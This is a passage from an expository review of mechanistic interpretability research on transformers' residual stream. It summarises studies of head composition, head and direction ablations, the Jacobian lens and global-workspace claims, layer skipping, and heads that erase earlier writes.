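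Wang compares each score with the spread of scores expected if the reader's directions were randomly rotated relative to the writer's while all their strengths stayed the same. In untrained models, only 2 or 3 percent of head pairs score more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many score that far below it. In the trained models, 70 to 89 percent of head pairs score more than two standard deviations above or below chance. The table gives the percentages above and below separately for some of the models, including two that Wang examined during training.

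| Model | Queries (above / below) | Keys (above / below) | Values (above / below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 61 / 27 | 55 / 34 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia-160m, step 1,000 | 73 / 0 | 61 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m, step 143,000 | 65 / 16 | 50 / 27 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 1,000 | 84 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 143,000 | 52 / 12 | 55 / 14 | 27 / 50 |

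Wang calls pairs above the upper limit "super-coupled" and pairs below the lower limit "avoidant". Coupling appears within the first thousand training steps, while avoidance develops almost entirely after that and keeps growing until training ends. Avoidance is most common for values, where avoidant pairs outnumber super-coupled ones in all seven trained models.

These percentages count the departures from chance that are statistically clear, whether or not they are large. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, Wang reports that a complete absence of overlap would lie 36 standard deviations below chance, so one standard deviation is only about 3 percent of the chance level. The median avoidant value pair in that model lies 10 standard deviations below chance. If its scores vary about as much as those of the reported pair, its squared score is about 28 percent below chance, and the two heads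 still overlap nearly three quarters as much as random ones would. By the same estimate, the median coupled pair is 40 to 50 percent above chance. The picture of components broadcasting on separate radio frequencies fits a few extreme pairs much better than it fits these typical ones.

For the extreme pairs, Wang used a stricter standard, comparing each connection with others of the same type over the same number of layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 connections between heads met it. These connections often span much of the model. About 13 percent of head pairs ten or eleven layers apart have one, compared with about 6 percent of pairs in adjacent layers. For every induction head, the head that scored highest for writing to its keys was a known previous-token head. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' not finding a narrow key channel, because a match can be strong overall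 while spreading over many directions.

Neurons show a different pattern. In GPT-2 small, most pairs of neurons are no more aligned than expected by chance, but in 2,066 pairs the cosine between one neuron's writing direction and the other's reading direction is at least 0.5 in absolute value. Essentially no pairs would reach that level by chance.

### Other ways to measure overlap

The composition score gives most weight to a component's strongest directions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, consider this a weakness, partly because common ways of simplifying a model's weights change the score substantially. Their alternative ignores strength and measures only how much two subspaces overlap. If two 64-dimensional subspaces share exactly ten perpendicular directions and don't otherwise overlap,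 it gives 10.

The two measures agree well over all head pairs in GPT-2 small, but hardly at all among the pairs in either one's top 3 percent. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used the rankings to find heads with known roles in the task with the two names, their measure scored 0.395 on average and the other scored 0.265, where 1 is perfect. Wang treats strength as part of the connection because a reader barely responds to a direction it weights very little. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different lists of "strongest links".

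Heads that do similar work can also write to subspaces that overlap to very different degrees. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines five GPT-2 heads that write information about a token's position, each mostly within a two-dimensional subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, where chance is 0.004, one pair of these subspaces overlaps heavily, at 0.61, while another pair is almost separate, at 0.02.

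Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared heads within one layer of a small four-layer model, giving more weight to directions along which real data vary. Most of the heads help attend to the previous token. Compared with random subspaces, the subspaces that different heads read from overlap about as much or slightly less, and those they write to overlap about as much or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects "very weak" and suggest that heads may divide up the reading because several can take in more of the stream than one. The comparison gives little support to the idea that every head has a private region of the stream.

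### Removing one community of heads

A clustering algorithm divided the well-connected heads of GPT-2 small into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, so Wang tested whether it was responsible for copying.

In the test, the model reads 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens again. The first copy is unpredictable, but a model that can copy from its context predicts the second almost perfectly. In GPT-2 small, the average loss falls from 12.61 nats (the usual unit of loss) on the first copy to 0.21 on the second. Wang then froze each of the 30 heads at its average output, so the heads still wrote something but no longer responded to the text. This removed 94.7 percent of the improvement between copies. Freezing random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, typically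 removed 1.9 percent.

Freezing the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent of the copying, and freezing the other 25 heads removed 72.9 percent. These figures add up to more than 100, so much of the copying depends on both groups. The 25 heads can also partly compensate for one another. Freezing one of them, the previous-token head, removed only 1.9 percent, and freezing the other 24 removed 13.5 percent, far less in total than freezing all 25. The map thus identified heads that matter for copying but that a search for individual induction heads would miss.

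The results are less clear in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Freezing it removed 97.1 percent of copying, but freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 90.5 percent, since half of their heads had to come from the community itself. Random sets from outside the community removed only 2.9 percent. In GPT-Neo, even random sets from outside the community removed 63.5 percent, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. Nobody has tested the other four communities of GPT-2 small in this way, so it is unknown whether they also correspond to abilities.

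Freezing heads also leaves the stream itself untouched. The experiment shows that the weights can identify a group of heads that work together, but not which directions they use.

### Deleting two directions from the stream

Wang's second experiment does alter the stream, by deleting two directions from it. To choose them, Wang first found the directions that heads, embeddings and the unembedding use most in total, counting each matrix equally. From the top ten, Wang picked the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token, because copying depends on position. The experiment sets the stream's component along both directions to zero at every position, before every layer and before the unembedding.

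The table shows how much each model's copying fell and how much its loss on ordinary text rose. Wang left out GPT-Neo because deleting two random directions already destroyed most of its copying.

| Model | Copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
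| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3 percent of copying and raised the ordinary loss by at most 0.2 nats. So the chosen directions are important, but whether they are important specifically for copying depends on the model.

In the Pythia models the damage is general. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model whose loss has risen by 9.7 nats has lost almost all its ability to predict text, and its failure to copy is unsurprising. In GPT-2 small, a rise of 1.6 nats means that the correct token typically gets a fifth of its former probability. That is serious, but copying was damaged far more. The loss on the repeated tokens rose from 0.25 to 11.89 nats, while the loss on their first appearance hardly changed. Deleting the two directions in which the stream varies most destroyed slightly less copying in this model but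 raised the ordinary loss by 7.0 nats, so Wang's choice was much more selective.

In Pythia-2.8B, the choice did worse than the two main directions for position, which destroyed slightly more copying (87.9 percent) with less damage to the model (6.5 nats). Pythia models also have no position embedding matrix, so Wang had to run them on random text to find the directions that carry position, which means the selection for these models did not come from the weights alone.

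Some of the damage may come from setting the two directions of the stream to zero, which also removes any constant they carry. Wang froze the outputs of the community of heads at their average because setting them to zero would also remove a constant that later components depend on. Fixing each direction at its average value would meet the matching condition of Craver and colleagues more closely.

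### Possible channels and actual traffic

The weights show which channels are available, but Wang states that the map does not measure how much they are used. Two heads can match closely and still exchange nothing on a given text if the first writes very little or the second attends to another position. Normalization can also shrink what the second head receives.

A poor match doesn't rule out influence either, since a signal can pass through a component in between. Yamagiwa and colleagues found little overlap between the outputs of duplicate-token heads and the keys of an inhibition head, although experiments on the running model had linked the heads.

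A further problem is that many models, including Pythia, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between two tokens. The composition score leaves out this rotation, which comes between the query and key weights, so Merullo and colleagues regard query and key scores as unavailable for such models. The rotation does not affect value scores, so the most striking finding about avoidance does not depend on how one handles it.

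There are a few comparisons between weights and behavior. In GPT-2 small, the closely matched pairs of neurons tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wang also froze the 1,000 neurons that best match the inputs of the induction heads. This removed 19.5 percent of copying, while freezing random neurons removed 0.1 percent. But freezing only the top 100 removed less than 1 percent.

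*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares weights with the measured responses of ten heads to changes in the output of earlier heads. A head tends to respond more strongly the better its query weights match what the earlier heads write, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Matches with key and value weights show no clear relation to the response. The correlation for queries is well above chance, but with only ten heads it isn't enough to predict responses from weights. The results suggest that weights may reveal more about how much heads actually communicate through queries than through keys or values.

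### Does avoidance limit interference?

If bandwidth is scarce, a model would benefit from heads that read as little as possible of what they don't need. Learned avoidance looks like such an adaptation. It is absent before training, and it is most common for values, where a head would pass on any interference it picked up. But Wang does not explain it and calls the large number of avoidant value pairs an open question.

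Training can produce this kind of separation, at least in a toy model. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model to store more features than it had dimensions while a head attended to certain pairs of them. The features that mattered to the head became perpendicular to all the others. The researchers also prove that, in a model of this kind, features end up perpendicular when the training objective penalizes interference. That penalty was built into the toy model's training, whereas a language model's training penalizes interference only where it makes predictions worse.

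Experiments also provide evidence that one kind of separation is useful. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied models the size of GPT-2 small, in which heads write almost at right angles to the direction that the unembedding reads for the predicted token. Chance alone would produce an angle near 90 degrees, so Oskin tested whether the angle has a function by rotating the heads' values 10 degrees toward that direction. This raised the loss 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size did. The difference almost disappeared when each position kept its own value instead of averaging values across positions. This suggests that the separation stops attention from blurring the predictions forming at different positions.

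That experiment concerns heads and the unembedding, while Wang's avoidant pairs consist of two heads. Their avoidance has a simpler explanation. A reader has a fixed total of squared weight to distribute over the stream's dimensions, so if it reads some directions more than average, it has to read others less. Suppose a head in GPT-2 small puts 90 percent of its squared weight on 100 dimensions that are useful to it. The remaining 10 percent covers 668 dimensions, and a writer that uses only those will typically have a squared score of 0.1/668, about a ninth of the chance level. The pair would count as strongly avoidant even if interference did no harm.

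The order of events in training counts somewhat against this explanation, because coupling comes well before avoidance, and specialization alone might produce both at once. But specialization could still account for the delay. In Pythia-2.8B after 1,000 steps, 56 percent of value pairs were above chance and none were below, as if most heads were still using the same few directions. If heads later took on different tasks, that alone would make many pairs overlap less.

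The benefit would also be modest for a typical pair. Overlap is measured as a squared score, and interference grows with its square root, so an overlap 28 percent below chance reduces interference by only about 15 percent. Small reductions over thousands of pairs could still add up. A version of Oskin's experiment could test this by rotating a head's value weights toward the writes it avoids and comparing the damage with the damage from random rotations. Until then, avoidance is only weak evidence of scarce bandwidth.

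### Links, shared directions and parts

The scores for pairs of components fit the view that the stream is only a relation. Each score depends on the directions of two components relative to each other, so rotating the whole stream leaves every score unchanged. A channel between two heads, like the communication subspace between V1 and V2, would change if training altered only the reader. A complete list of virtual weights would contain everything in Wang's map.

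The two deleted directions are harder to describe in this way because so many components use them. Editing the input weights of every component to ignore the two directions would have nearly the same effect as deleting them from the stream, so the elimination test doesn't rule out the relational view here. But that description requires thousands of separate changes, while the experimenter only removed two numbers at each position. The changes go together because the components share a medium.

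It is less clear that the two directions form a distinct part of the model. When Wang ranked directions by how much the components of GPT-2 small use them, the totals declined smoothly, with no gap between a few common directions and the rest. Selecting the pair also required knowing in advance that copying depends on position. In GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, deleting the pair affects copying much more than other prediction, as one would expect if the pair had a specific function. In the Pythia models, deleting it damages prediction generally, including copying.

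## What the stream holds while a model runs

The weights show which components could exchange information, but not what they exchange on a given text. To find out, researchers run the model and record the stream at each layer and position, or change part of it during the run and observe how the prediction changes. These experiments provide evidence about how full the stream is and whether it is a single thing that persists from the first layer to the last.

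### Reading an unfinished stream

A widely used technique called the logit lens applies the unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It gives sensible words in the later layers and mostly noise in the early ones.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured the average effect of the remaining layers instead of ignoring it. Their Jacobian lens takes four steps for each layer:

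1. Run the model on a prompt and record the stream.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of the stream at that layer would change each coordinate of the final stream, at the same position and at later ones. The result is a d × d table called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which leaves one matrix, J.
4. Multiply the stream by J, then normalize it and apply the unembedding as usual.

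The averaging captures what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, but not how the model uses that direction on a particular prompt.

Suppose a stream is two numbers wide, a middle layer writes (1, 0) when the text implies a spider, and the unembedding reads the word "spider" along (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. Suppose also that later layers add, on average, 0.8 to the second coordinate for each unit on the first. Then J turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.8), and the Jacobian lens gives "spider" a score of 0.8. This is the same as reading the middle layer along (0.8, 1). Every token has such a direction at every layer, called its lens vector.

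The highest-scoring tokens often name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its middle layers show "spider".

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream and changed nothing outside those two directions. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, with a random replacement from the same category, the swap produced the answer matching the replacement 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had an answer, and that the effect doesn't come simply from some "8" contained in the "spider" vector.

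The same change can also affect computations in different ways. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

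To test whether other directions could have the same effect, Gurnee and colleagues built a second vector for each unspoken concept by averaging the stream over many prompts that imply it. Lens vectors accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of this vector's variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 percent, and this fell to 6 percent when the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. Most of the effect of swapping the rest had therefore passed through the lens vectors.

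The stream passes the intervention test because this change to it turns an 8 into a 6, which no adjustment of a brain's oxygen supply does. The ordinary swap also comes close to meeting the matching condition of Craver and colleagues because it reuses amounts already present in the stream, although the researchers applied it at every position and over many layers. As with Wang's two deleted directions, a defender of the relational view could reproduce each result, but only by editing what many separate readers receive.

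### How many things at once

To count the active lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each recorded stream as a sum of a few lens vectors with positive weights. They added vectors until the next one improved the match less than a random direction would. The count was close to zero in the first third of the model and typically around 25 from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through it. These 25 vectors never explained more than 10 percent of the stream's variance beyond what random directions did.

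The count is only coincidentally close to the 24 or 26 active features that linear readers can separate in 4,096 random dimensions. Lens vectors are not random directions, several of them often express the same idea, and the stream holds much else at the same time.

A second experiment came closer to counting ideas. The model read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers counted how many list words ranked in the lens's top 25 tokens at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared, however long the list became, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model cannot have remembered words it had not seen, so it was evidently representing the category through many of its members.

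New categories displaced old ones in the readout. After eight animals, a single color word made colors dominate it. In lists made of 20-word blocks, the previous category disappeared within a few words of each switch. Words within a block stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the old words disappeared because the category changed rather than because more tokens had passed.

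Each comma has its own stream, which starts from the comma's embedding and contains no animals until attention heads bring them in. After the switch, the heads at the next comma bring in colors instead. The streams at earlier positions still hold the animals for later heads to retrieve. No component has to delete the animals from any stream, so this differs from the memory management that Elhage and colleagues proposed, although it resembles a full memory discarding old entries.

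The counts also don't show that the width of the stream sets the limit. Heads may bring in only a few unrelated words because bringing in more seldom helps predict ordinary text. Task difficulty matters too. When told to think about two concepts at once, the model could hold both at one position, but it struggled with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept.

### Strong readers and relaying heads

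Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether components respond differently to lens vectors than to other directions. They gave each MLP a single direction as its input and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, lens vectors produced outputs about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions that individual neurons write along produced outputs about as large as random directions did. An MLP normally receives the whole stream, and its response to one direction depends on what else the stream contains, so the tenfold figure is only a rough guide to normal operation.

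Some attention heads seem to specialize in copying lens vectors from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues scored heads on how strongly they transmit these vectors and how well they keep them distinct, then selected the top 1 percent in the middle layers. They set the outputs of these heads to zero and compared the effects with those of removing random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Relaying heads removed | Random heads removed |
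|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the predicted token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | No lower than in the intact model |

In the last of these tests, the researchers added a lens vector to the streams of the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Without the relaying heads, the model gave almost no correct reports, but its ordinary predictions barely changed.

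In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find the evidence about heads inconclusive. The scores are averages, so each head might relay only a fragment of the lens vectors, or relay them imperfectly. They also point out that a method that looks for directions with large effects on future tokens should be expected to find influential ones. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) give this point a mathematical basis in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showing that the lens favors "coherent" features, which behave like the directions along which small changes grow most as they pass through the layers. The tenfold response may therefore come partly from how the lens selects its vectors. That objection has less force against the swaps, where the answer changed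 in the specific way the new concept required.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results through global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. In this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace of limited capacity makes it available to all of them. The researchers call the set of sparse combinations of lens vectors the J-space, and argue that its functional role is similar to that of the workspace. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

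In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, largely welcome the comparison but note that 25 active concepts is far above the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory. They suspect that the method inflates the number because several tokens can describe facets of one object or scene. The contents might be better understood as a single "state of mind". The later list experiments, with one or two unrelated words per layer, lowered the estimate, as they expected.

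Gurnee and colleagues also looked for ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of one interpretation into the workspace, by mixing the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the stream varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it lay close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The stream only adds, so the heads and MLPs must have produced the sharp switch, which is a reason to think the stream doesn't select its own contents.

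Other differences from a brain remain. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, and its vectors share the stream's dimensions with everything else. A standard transformer also lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain, although *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports the same signs of a workspace in two designs that run the same layers repeatedly. Gurnee and colleagues report that they found no clearly separate specialized processors and that the broadcasting they observed takes place within one pass through the layers.

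Erik Hoel objects more strongly. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he argues that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he also complains that Anthropic dropped most of the theory's requirements other than those that naturally come with the ability to report. This criticism matters for the claim about consciousness but doesn't change the recorded counts or the effects of the swaps.

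Butlin, Shiller and colleagues draw a distinction that is more useful for understanding the nature of the stream. They think the evidence strongly supports a "privileged set" of representations that the model can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. If arithmetic and creative writing each made some representations available by separate routes, "the J-space" would be a convenient name for many relations. There would be more reason to consider it a part of the model in its own right if common mechanisms govern all these representations. The limited capacity and the relaying heads are weak evidence for common mechanisms, but neither result would establish that the whole residual stream is such a part.

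### What the lens leaves out

The J-space is only one privileged portion of the stream, so its capacity is only part of the stream's total bandwidth. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with fixed line lengths, it breaks each line at about the right place, so it must be tracking the number of characters. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this, and replacing any numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties doesn't change where the line breaks. When researchers ask the model how long a line is, numbers appear at many positions, and the same replacement changes the answer from 46 to 65. The model uses line length in both tasks but represents it in the J-space only when it has to report it or reason with it.

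Removing the J-space leads to a similar conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active lens vectors at each position, excluding those for words the model was about to say. In the version covering the most layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected. This damage was much more selective than the general collapse Wang caused by deleting two heavily used directions from Pythia models.

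The lens may also miss some of the privileged content, because it has one vector per token and many concepts take several tokens to name. "Prompt injection", for example, can appear only as two separate words. So the figure of 25 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of concepts in the stream.

A broader but less specific measure is effective rank, which estimates how many directions contribute to a set of vectors. It equals

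exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th direction. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2.

In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) tracked effective rank in 14 models on prompts that ask them to choose among answers. The rank started high, fell to a minimum inside the model, and rose again. At this minimum, attention raised the effective rank and the MLPs lowered it in all six settings tested. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) gives some support from a much simpler setting, where effective rank rose from 12.9 to 25.4 at a transformer's first layer, while a comparable network without attention only compressed its input.

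Eliasof's measure compares the streams at different positions in a prompt. A low value means that those streams differ from one another along few directions. The number of features in each stream could stay the same while the streams became more alike, so these results do not establish that attention fills the stream and MLPs clear it.

In another intervention, which stays well within the model's natural range, Eliasof copied the streams of one candidate answer from a nearly identical prompt into the original run. At the compressed stage, this made that candidate the model's new top answer in about one example in ten. The effect is modest but specific to the candidate, and other changes of the same size had less effect in nearly all comparisons.

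### Does the code change with depth?

The logit lens could fail in early layers because they represent the same content as later layers but along different directions, or because the content is not there yet. Both explanations seem partly right.

A technique called the tuned lens helps to test whether early layers hold the next word along unfamiliar directions. For each layer, it fits a matrix and a constant to predict the model's final output from the stream. If the next word were there, the matrix should translate those directions into familiar ones. But Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the fitted matrix changed almost nothing. The tuned lens beat the logit lens in those layers only because of its constant, which is the same for every text. So these layers apparently contain little about the next word that a linear map could recover.

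In the early layers, the Jacobian lens vector for a word is almost at right angles to its logit-lens direction. Over roughly the next 20 percent of the model's depth, the average cosine between the two rises to about 0.7, and approaches 1 at the top. In the lower part of this range, the Jacobian lens often recovers unspoken concepts that the logit lens misses. On a prompt about the color of a planet, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens shows only fragments of words until more than halfway up the model.

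The stream's axes stay fixed through this change. As the algebra shows, all layers must share the same axes, and whatever a component writes remains a term in the sum. In the spider example, (1, 0) counts as "spider" at the middle layer because later components will turn it into something the unembedding can read. The same vector would not count as "spider" at the top, where no components remain to convert it. A direction's meaning therefore depends partly on the layers still to come. This favors a relational view of what the stream's contents mean, even though the numbers pass from layer to layer unchanged unless a component adds to them.

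### Growth and fading

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that the stream's length also increases rapidly through the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, while the layers' outputs grow more slowly. Some growth is expected when layers keep adding vectors. Later components could compensate by writing larger outputs, but most training procedures penalize large weights. Relative to the stream's length, each layer's contribution stays fairly steady in the first half, drops sharply around the middle, and grows again only in the last few layers.

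Components read a normalized copy of the stream, so old content can weaken as the stream's norm grows, even if nothing deletes it. If the norm rises from 10 to 50, later components receive an old write at a fifth of its former strength.

The direction of the writes also changes. In most of the first half of the model, a layer's output points slightly against the existing stream, and in the second half slightly along it. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them, but they caution that an overall angle is hard to interpret when features are in superposition, so evidence for deletion has to come from more specific experiments.

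### Which later layers use earlier writes

A write that remains in the stream may still go unused. To find out who uses it, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, so that the next layer received the stream without the skipped layer's contribution. For every later layer, they calculated

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is what that layer normally adds to the stream and c′ is what it adds after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later layer was unaffected.

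Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers' output much less, but affected the current prediction about as much. The second-half layers therefore seem to do important work without relying much on one another. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions, skipping second-half layers made little difference, apart from a few near the top.

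This experiment lets the damage spread through every layer in between. In another, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution only from the input of a single later layer. The strongest effects formed a sparse pattern, and interacting layers were not always close together. So some of what a layer writes to the stream passes through many layers before another layer uses it directly.

These results weaken the case for a crowded stream in the upper half. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that the stream might carry information between many pairs of early and late layers at once. If the later layers mostly adjust the prediction and use little of one another's output, fewer messages have to stay readable. The stream there serves less to pass information between layers and more as a running total for the unembedding. However, the main measurements come from only ten mathematics problems.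 Csordás and colleagues also took the largest effect over positions and prompts, which shows whether a link is ever strong but not how often.

Csordás and colleagues' results also conflict with Anthropic's. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they found no sign that later steps of an arithmetic problem use later layers, and information at the input positions stopped mattering about halfway through the layers. But when Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens shows 21 at about 71 percent of the model's depth, 42 slightly later, and 49 near the top. Patching experiments confirmed this order. Opus may use its depth differently from Llama, but nobody has run both sets of experiments on the same model.

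### Is it one lasting item?

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested continuity directly by recording the stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last position of 1,000 texts. Each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates correlated strongly with the same coordinate one step later, usually above 0.8 even in early layers and more strongly in later ones. But mutual information between successive values, which measures how much one reveals about the other, fell sharply in the early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model redistributes information while moving toward simpler, more linear features.

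The strong correlations between neighboring layers are less informative than they look, because any process of modest additions would produce them. If a layer adds something unrelated to the old value, with three quarters of its standard deviation, the correlation between old and new is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. Strong correlations between neighbors are also weak evidence of how similar the stream is at the two ends of the model. With unrelated additions and a correlation of 0.95 at each of 63 steps, the first and last values would have a correlation of only about 0.04, so a stream that changes gradually can still end up almost entirely different.

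The stream can remain the same stream while its contents change, as blood does. The transformer's architecture guarantees continuity by copying the whole vector forward before each addition. The stream at one position therefore arguably passes the persistence test for the length of one run. This does not extend across positions, because each position has its own stream.

Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the stream to unusual values in the middle of a run. After changes in early layers, it tended to drift back toward its original state, which they tentatively describe as self-correcting. After changes in later layers, it moved in a regular way but did not return. Copying alone would have preserved the displacement exactly, so the correction must have come from what the heads and MLPs wrote in response. So although the stream passes the test and persists as a medium does, it is not a thing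 with dynamics of its own, because the components determine its state.

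## Whether later layers delete earlier content

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some heads and neurons remove content that other components have written, perhaps because the stream's bandwidth is scarce. Weights, recordings and interventions now provide good evidence that this removal happens, although the results seem at first to conflict about where in the model it happens and what it targets. Nobody has established that scarce bandwidth is the reason.

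### What an eraser can remove

Deletion acts on a direction in the stream rather than on a particular message. Suppose component A writes 3u to the stream, where u is a direction of length 1, and component B writes 2u as part of an unrelated computation. A later component, the eraser, reads along u and writes back the negative of what it finds. It reads 5 and writes −5u, which removes both contributions. An eraser that reads only u cannot remove A's 3u and leave B's 2u, because the stream would contain the same 5u if A had written 1u and B had written 4u.

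A could make its writes recognizable by adding a label. If A always writes 3u + 3v, and no other component uses v, an eraser can read 3 along v and write −3u − 3v, which leaves B's 2u in place. But the label needs a dimension of its own, which offsets much of the space that erasing saves.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer layer can clear a stored value exactly. Normalization makes this difficult because the layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream, which preserves a stored vector's direction but not its length. If the vector has length 3 and the copy has length 1, writing the negative of the copy leaves a vector of length 2. One of their constructions avoids this by storing values as vectors of length 1, which an MLP can read and cancel. If another part of the layer writes a new value to the same place, the layer overwrites the old value. For vectors of other lengths, they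 use a layer that repeats the original computation with every sign flipped, which writes the exact negative of the original output.

These proofs concern an idealized transformer in which each layer can select the coordinates it reads and each value has its own reserved coordinates. They show that deletion is possible, but not that trained models do it.

Some trained models leave used content in the residual stream. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines small two-layer models that sort lists. When the researchers removed the first attention layer's output right after the first MLP had read it, the answer usually stayed the same, so the models had been carrying content they no longer needed to the end without harm. In a few models the removal caused failures, at least some of them because the second attention layer still used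 other parts of the stream. This is weak evidence against the idea that models routinely delete used content, since a small sorting model may have plenty of room in its residual stream.

### A head whose output disappears

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked for deletion in a four-layer model with a stream 512 numbers wide. They define erasure as a sequence: one component writes something, later components read and use it, and then an erasing component reads it and writes the negative. To follow a write through the model, they use the projection ratio:

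PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the component's output and a is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the stream contains as much along b as the component wrote, and 0 means nothing is left in that direction. In the example with A and B, the ratio for A's write is (5 × 3)/3² = 1.67 before the eraser acts and 0 afterward. If another component then writes 3u to represent something else, the ratio returns to 1. The projection ratio, like an eraser, therefore depends on how much lies along a direction, regardless of which component wrote it.

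On 300 samples of training text, the output of one first-layer head kept a ratio near 1 until the third layer, where the attention heads reduced the ratio to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote against the output and together removed a median of 90.7 percent of it. The middle half of cases ranged from 70 to 113 percent, so the heads sometimes removed more than the original amount.

Opposite writes alone don't show erasure, because an earlier third component could cause both writes with no link between them, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Janiak and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the first head's output from what the six heads read into their values, while leaving it in the stream. This raised the ratio after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. They conclude that about 85 percent of the layer's erasure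 depends on the heads reading the first head's output.

This is good evidence that the heads erase, although Janiak and colleagues stress that it comes from one head in one small model. They did not test the middle step of their definition, in which other components use the content, or check whether anything used the cleared directions afterward. One of their results suggests that part of the erased output carried little information. They measured how strongly the head seemed to favor four words, including "bottom" and "Church", when each was the right continuation, and found that giving the head unrelated text as input hardly changed the result. Along those directions, the head wrote nearly the same thing regardless of its input. A constant takes up little bandwidth, because a component that reads it can compensate by shifting its threshold, so deleting one would free little room.

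### Neurons that reinforce or reduce what they read

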